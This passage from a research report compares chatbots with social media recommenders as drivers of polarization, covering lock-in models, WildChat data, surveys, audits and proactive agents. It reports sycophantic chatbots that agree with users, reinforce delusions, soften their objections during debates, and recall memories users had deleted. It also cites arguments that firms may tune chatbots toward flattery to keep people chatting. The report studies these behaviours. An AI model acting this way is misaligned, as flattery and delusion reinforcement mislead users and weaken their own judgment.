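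Taori and Hashimoto assume that the human examples stay the same over time, which they list as a limitation. Chatbots may break this assumption by changing what people think and write. If people's own examples pick up a fraction c of the model's extra bias, the same reasoning gives a limit of δ/[(1 − q)(1 − c)]. When people supply half the new examples and absorb half the bias, the limit doubles from 2δ to 4δ. If they absorb all of it, their examples no longer dilute the model's bias.

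### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled people whose views do change. In the model, a chatbot and its users estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each user makes a new, imprecise measurement. The chatbot combines the users' current estimates and reports the result, and each user combines this report with her own measurements. She wrongly treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier estimate. She therefore counts her evidence twice and becomes overconfident, and her inflated confidence feeds into the chatbot's next report.

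How far this goes depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's stated belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes permanently locked in to a false value if

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and otherwise converges on the truth. With 100 users and both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44. Old evidence then comes back from each round trip with 44% more weight than before, and early errors soon overwhelm every new measurement. With both weights at 0.08, the product is 0.64 and the errors fade.

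Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person usually falls as a group grows, so a chatbot's popularity may not be enough to cause lock-in. If the chatbot's total trust in its users stayed at 1 however many there were, lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than their own evidence. The result also doesn't show how wrong the group will be, since even a small permanent error counts as false.

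The researchers then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held a view on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" played by the same model. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert, but it only summarized the group's own views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. Views therefore became more extreme but less polarized, because everyone ended up on the same side. The simulation included no real people or outside evidence.

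### Less variety in what people ask

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. They removed messages that looked automated, extracted the concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They considered diversity high if two concepts picked at random were usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

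Over the year, this diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, so there was no general decline. The researchers reasoned that newer versions of a model had learned from more recent human data, so they also tested whether the trend changed when the website switched to a newer version. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three switches they could test. Results from other measures were mostly similar for two of the switches but mixed for the third. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two estimates were statistically significant.

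Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different people or be better suited to particular tasks. The analysis also can't show whether users' ideas passed into the new model and back to users, which would be needed to demonstrate the full loop. The researchers suggest that AI companies, which have the users and the records, could run randomized experiments.

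### More alike or just as far apart

A chatbot that simply agrees with each user leaves their views as far apart as they were, while one that gives everyone the same reply draws them together, as in the *Financial Times* analysis. A chatbot that has learned from all its users might do some of both. If two users start at 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's reply, a reply at 55 to both shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 36. Replies halfway between 55 and each user's own view shrink it only to 38. Sycophancy would therefore slow the convergence that a shared model might otherwise cause.

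Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, and that lock-in could still occur in each. Under their condition, however, a loop with a single user locks in only if λ₁ × λ₂ is above 1, so the user or the chatbot must trust the other's view more than its own evidence. A chatbot that defers to its user may well meet that condition.

The WildChat analysis measured which concepts people wrote about, not their opinions about them. Someone who asks a chatbot for arguments against abortion and someone who asks for arguments in favour raise the same concept, so the concepts users raise can become less diverse while their opinions remain just as far apart.

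## Where the comparison with social media holds and where it fails

Chatbots and social media feeds both form a feedback loop with a user, in which they respond to the user and influence what the user does next. Some differences between them should make a chatbot's loop stronger, and others should make it weaker. In this table, "stronger" means more likely than a recommender's loop to make a user's leaning grow.

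| Point of comparison | Recommender system | Chatbot | Effect on the chatbot's loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adapts to | Clicks, likes and viewing time | The user's own words, plus memory | Faster, but not necessarily stronger |
| Tuning to approval | Predicted engagement | Ratings by users and paid raters | Similar |
| Separating the user's choice from the system's effect | Hard | Hard | None, but it weakens the evidence on both |
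| Where the content comes from | Other people's posts and videos | Written for this user | Stronger for private or unusual beliefs |
| Other people | Visible, with likes, status and conflict | Absent | Weaker for hostility, perhaps stronger for certainty |
| Objections | The user has to find another post | The chatbot can answer or raise them | Stronger or weaker, depending on the chatbot |
| How people use it | Scrolling through posts | Often asking for advice | More influence, whichever way the reply leans |
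| Who gets the same content | Every feed is different | A few models serve most users | Weaker, unless replies are personalized |
| What lasts | Followed accounts | Memory and saved chats | Unknown |
| Who starts | The system fills the feed | Usually the user | Weaker, but agents are changing this |
| Checks by outsiders | Automated accounts, browser extensions | Test conversations, donated chat logs | None directly, but problems are harder to find |

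### Adapting to users and seeking approval

A chatbot can adapt to a user sooner than a feed can. When Baumann and colleagues ran automated accounts on TikTok, the feed took up to 200 videos to start favouring the accounts' interests, whereas a user can tell a chatbot in one sentence that she distrusts vaccines.

A recommender can learn from behaviour that a user never puts into words. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that changed the ranking of only about 0.25% of the videos recommended each day to treated users. The change substantially affected their later engagement, apparently because the recommender learned from it. The experiment did not measure beliefs. A chatbot's underlying model normally stays the same between updates, so until the next update a user's reactions affect only her own context and memory.

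Companies can tune both recommender systems and chatbots to win approval, and Northwestern University researchers Brady and Finkel base their analogy on this in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They argue that social media companies polarized users as a by-product of selling their attention to advertisers, and they expect the same from chatbots that carry advertising. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks the advertisements were bringing in more than $100 million a year at an annualized rate. OpenAI says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that a company that needs people to keep chatting may design a more flattering chatbot even if no advertiser influences its answers.

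This argument assumes that flattery keeps people chatting, which the experiments on users' preferences were too short to show. In the thirty-decision experiment, people slightly preferred the default chatbot to the more sycophantic one. The default chatbot also brought opposite sides closer in that experiment, although Brady and Finkel say that the encouraging findings come from chatbots designed to challenge users. Their argument is therefore better as a warning about what companies might build than as a description of current chatbots.

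According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), researchers and recommender platforms recognized that short-term signals often diverge from users' longer-term interests, and began to optimize for long-term value. But they mostly measured that value by whether people kept using the platform. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. If it measured satisfaction by how many people kept their subscriptions, it too would be treating continued use as a stand-in for users' long-term interests.

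### Content written for one person

A recommender can show a user only what somebody has already made. The case study *When the Loop Closes* (2026) argues that a chatbot instead reflects and elaborates on the user's existing way of seeing things. Suppose a man believes his neighbour is sending him signals with her porch light. YouTube has no videos about this neighbour, though it may have some about people with similar fears. A chatbot can discuss the porch light for as long as he likes and suggest what each flicker might mean.

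A shortage of content can also limit how far a feed narrows. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, eight TikTok accounts got only six videos on climate change in 15 days. A chatbot could write six replies on the topic in a few minutes.

A recommender can pass on material that a chatbot would refuse to write. In the study by Chen and colleagues, YouTube often followed one extremist video with suggestions for others, made by people who meant what they said. Developers train chatbots not to produce such material, with varying success. A feed might therefore show a user drawn to an established extremist movement more extreme material than a chatbot would.

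A chatbot's ability to write should matter most for beliefs about the user's own life, such as a quarrel with a sister or a suspicion about a colleague. Nobody else has published anything about these, so a feed has little to offer. This may be one reason the most worrying evidence on chatbots concerns delusions and personal disputes, although people also particularly want support on these subjects.

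### Opponents and an audience

Social media has a second feedback loop through other users. Brady and Finkel point out that people who get likes and shares for posting moral outrage learn to post more of it. A chatbot user has no audience to impress or status to gain. She also avoids the hostile posts that made people feel colder towards the other party in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. A private chat should therefore generally cause less affective polarization than a feed.

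Brady and Finkel predict the opposite. They think long, flattering sessions will convince users of the "idiocy and turpitude" of people who disagree with them. This could happen if a chatbot joined in when a user insulted her opponents, but they offer no direct evidence that it does.

A private chat also removes a source of doubt, because only the chatbot can correct a user's false claim. On social media, a stranger may correct it too.

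### The Collective Intelligence Project's survey

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* reports the best-known direct comparison, a survey that asked more than 2,000 people around the world how AI and social media affected their certainty about their important beliefs.

| Reported effect | AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| Less certain | 4.8% | 13.9% |
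| Remainder | 50.7% | 47.6% |

People who said they had become more certain outnumbered those who had begun to doubt by about nine to one for AI and about three to one for social media. The organization surveyed two samples of just over 1,000 people each, so chance probably does not explain these differences, whichever sample answered the questions. It calls the combined sample "semi-representative", so the exact percentages may not hold for the world's population.

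Self-reports can show how people experience the two technologies, and more people seem to find social media unsettling. They are much weaker evidence of whether people's beliefs changed, because people often misjudge what has influenced them, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, even the sycophantic chatbot did not make people more certain over time.

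People may also have been thinking of different subjects when they answered the two questions. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and a social media feed for political news has few occasions to doubt an important belief while using the chatbot. Becoming more certain can also be justified, as when a user checks a fact and finds she was right.

The Collective Intelligence Project attributes the extra certainty to sycophancy. That may be partly right, but the same figures could result if chatbots gave people good evidence for true beliefs, or if angry strangers on social media made people doubt theirs. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* claims that the more people talk to AI, the more certain they become. The published figures do not support this, because they compare chatbots with social media rather than light chatbot users with heavy ones.

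A better test would randomly assign people to read about an issue in a social media feed, discuss it with a chatbot on its default settings, or do neither. Researchers would need to measure how certain people were of their beliefs before and after, and check whether those beliefs were accurate, since becoming more certain of something true isn't harmful.

In the same survey, 77.4% of respondents agreed that AI systems should offer other viewpoints or corrections when users discuss something inaccurate, yet most participants in the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the agreeing chatbot. People may sincerely want chatbots to correct errors in general and still enjoy being told they were right about, for example, their boss.

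### Advice and objections

People often ask chatbots what to do or what is true, and many trust the answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% of respondents trust AI chatbots, while about 34% trust the companies that make them. CJR describes research in which all twenty people interviewed preferred getting news from AI to going directly to a publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased.

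Trust increases a reply's effect, whichever view the reply favors. In the first section's calculation, trust determines *a*, the share of the gap that a user closes after each reply. Raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the results after 30 exchanges as follows.

| Reply's position relative to the user's (k) | Leaning with a = 0.1 | Leaning with a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (a fifth further out) | 1.81 times the original | 3.24 times |
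| 1.0 (the same) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 (a fifth closer to the middle) | 0.55 | 0.29 |

A trusted chatbot is more dangerous than a feed if its replies are more extreme than what the user said, and more useful if they are milder. Users' trust in a chatbot is not enough to predict which kind of reply it will give.

A chatbot's ability to answer objections can also either mislead a user or correct her. A video cannot respond to a viewer's doubts, so she has to search elsewhere and might find a better source. A chatbot can respond to her specific doubt immediately. If her doubt is justified, a persuasive reply could stop her from looking for that better source, but if she is mistaken, the chatbot can explain why better than most videos could. It can also raise an objection she had not considered, although the debates run by Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues suggest that it may soon soften its opposition.

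### A few models for everyone

A social media recommender gives each user a different set of posts. Qiu and colleagues think language models, by contrast, may lock whole groups of people into the same beliefs. The *Financial Times* analysis is based on the idea that if two people with opposing views get the same reply, the chatbot cannot be amplifying both their leanings. The drawback is that an error in a popular model reaches far more people than an error in one user's feed.

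This difference will shrink if chatbots adapt more to each user's politics. CJR quotes Sam Altman saying that ChatGPT should take a middle position by default but let users "push it pretty far", whether they want it to be conservative or "super woke". A user who did this would know she had chosen the slant. The chatbot's memory could have a similar effect without her noticing, but CJR points out that no study has directly tested how personalization changes the news chatbots present.

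### Followed accounts and memory

A chatbot's memory might preserve the effects of earlier conversations, as the accounts a user follows on X seem to preserve the effects of its algorithm. But the people who run those accounts keep posting new material, often with a political aim. A note in memory that a user opposes gun control adds nothing new by itself, and it influences a reply only if the model uses it.

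Users can also inspect the accounts they follow more easily than the notes a chatbot keeps about them. They can scroll through the list of accounts and remove one, whereas the system writes most of a chatbot's notes. Deleting those notes may not always work. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that some chatbots could bring up memories after users had deleted them.

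### What outsiders can check

Researchers can audit feeds with automated accounts (Haroon and colleagues used 100,000) or with browser extensions that real users install. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* uses AI agents to run such accounts and separates who each user appears to be from how the account behaves.

Researchers can test chatbots with simulated users too. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine models with 30 user profiles, running each profile three times per model, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Chatbots are in one respect easier to audit than feeds, because researchers can change a single sentence in a conversation and compare the model's replies to the two versions.

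However, these 810 conversations went through an API, an interface that lets programs query a model directly, while most people use an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that results could differ between the chat app and the API, between stages of a conversation, and between tests of the same model at different times. A study that tested only the API could therefore miss some of the behaviour that app users see. The paper also reports high rates of delusion-reinforcing behaviour in GPT-4o and improvements in ChatGPT-5, although ChatGPT-5 was still sycophantic and neither model pushed back much.

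Testing the apps is slower, and companies may not allow it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested live chatbots with automated queries, but sent only 150 every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that pace, 100,000 conversations of ten turns each would take more than two years on a single service. The paper also warns that platforms' terms of service may restrict browser automation, even for research. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), which examines audits under European law, notes that the same prompt can produce different answers and that outsiders cannot see companies' decisions about what to moderate.

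The biggest gap in the evidence concerns real conversations. The posts in a feed are usually public even if the selection is private, but a chatbot writes its replies for one person. In CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026), Jeff Sebo of New York University warns that this could make political bias even harder to detect in chatbots than in social media algorithms. Users can donate their chat logs, but those who do, such as the nineteen people in the study by Mehta and colleagues, may not be typical.

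### Recommenders with language models inside

The comparison assumes that recommenders and chatbots are separate, which is becoming less true. A platform can, for example, use a language model to sort its recommendations. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested this with the viewing histories of 97 American YouTube users, divided into 9,848 overlapping sessions. For each session, a model received summaries of ten videos the person had watched and of up to 30 that YouTube had recommended next, then reordered the recommendations.

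When instructed only to personalize, the models ordered videos in a way that matched the user's interests better than YouTube's order did, but they also narrowed the range of political views near the top. Two of the three models moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who already watched such videos. The third did not, and Ghasemian and colleagues suggest its guardrails were the reason, because it also declined most requests that were explicitly partisan.

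The researchers then told the models to broaden the range of views and rank problematic videos lower. This short instruction substantially reduced exposure to those videos with all three models, and the lists still matched users' interests better than YouTube's own. Instructions also make a large difference in chatbots.

The study used a language model to identify problematic videos, and human raters agreed with only 62% of its positive labels. It also did not test how viewers would respond to the new lists, so it covers only the recommender's side of the feedback loop. Still, it suggests that YouTube's apparent moderating effect on its most partisan viewers might not last if the platform switched to this kind of ranking.

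Language models are also influencing how recommenders work. A generative recommender still recommends existing content, but it produces a code for the next item step by step instead of scoring every available item separately. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether such systems narrow what people see the way older ones can.

### Chatbots that start the exchange

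Chatbots are also becoming more like feeds. According to VentureBeat, ChatGPT Pulse gives users a daily personalized digest and can learn from what they ask to see. OpenAI's Fidji Simo argues in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that the real breakthrough will be assistants that help people reach their goals without waiting for a prompt.

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot detected that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar and suggested two meals for delivery. At first, Dots were available mainly to people on expensive plans, but OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

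Meta released a similar agent, Muse, three weeks before Dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that helps people meet their goals and also suggests ideas. It remembers users' preferences between sessions and can turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half.

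An ordinary chatbot will probably never bring up immigration with a user who never mentions it. An agent that starts conversations has to choose topics, as a recommender does, and it also writes the messages. If a user reads an article it sends her about immigration, the agent might store her interest and send more. She would then have a feed from the same agent that answers her questions. The examples OpenAI and Meta have shown are mostly practical, such as ordering dinner, and there is no evidence yet on how such agents affect political beliefs.

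The published safeguards mainly concern the actions agents take. Keverenge reports that Dots use read-only tools for background research, and that users can require approval for certain actions. These safeguards protect a user from an unwanted purchase, but not from a one-sided choice of articles. Constantin reports that Muse carries no advertising and that Meta promises to keep conversations out of its advertising systems. As long as Meta keeps that promise, it has one less reason to maximize the time people spend with Muse.

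### What recommenders can and cannot predict about chatbots

Research on recommenders offers lessons for studying chatbots. Taking chatbots away from long-time users for a month could miss changes that had already happened, as could switching off X's algorithm, so researchers should also study people who are just starting to use chatbots. The YouTube audits show that recommendations can be one-sided without becoming more extreme. Likewise, a count of sycophantic replies doesn't by itself show that a chatbot's replies are becoming more extreme.

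On YouTube, a tiny minority of viewers accounted for most of the time spent on extremist videos. This does not show that harmful chatbot use is similarly concentrated, but if it is, an experiment with a thousand ordinary users could find almost no average effect and miss serious harm to a few people. This possibility is a reason to study vulnerable groups separately.

The social media results cannot be used to predict how far a chatbot will shift a user's views, or in which direction. YouTube's recommendations depend on which videos exist and which channels people subscribe to, and the rightward shift on X probably depended on which activists its algorithm promoted. A chatbot has no stock of videos and no activists to promote.

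The argument that chatbots will polarize users because social media did depends partly on whether social media actually polarized users. Brown and colleagues, studying YouTube, and Gauthier and colleagues, studying X, both found a pull to the right, not towards opposite extremes. If chatbots closely resembled these systems, the best prediction would be modest average effects that varied from company to company. The weak evidence for YouTube rabbit holes also doesn't show that chatbots are safe, because a chatbot can keep elaborating a belief that nobody has made a video about.

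Experiments with chatbots are a much better guide to the effects of single conversations than any analogy with social media. The analogy would be most useful for predicting the effects of months of use, on which there is little direct evidence. But that prediction depends on whether a chatbot's memory preserves a user's leaning, as the accounts people follow on social media seem to, and researchers have not yet tested this.
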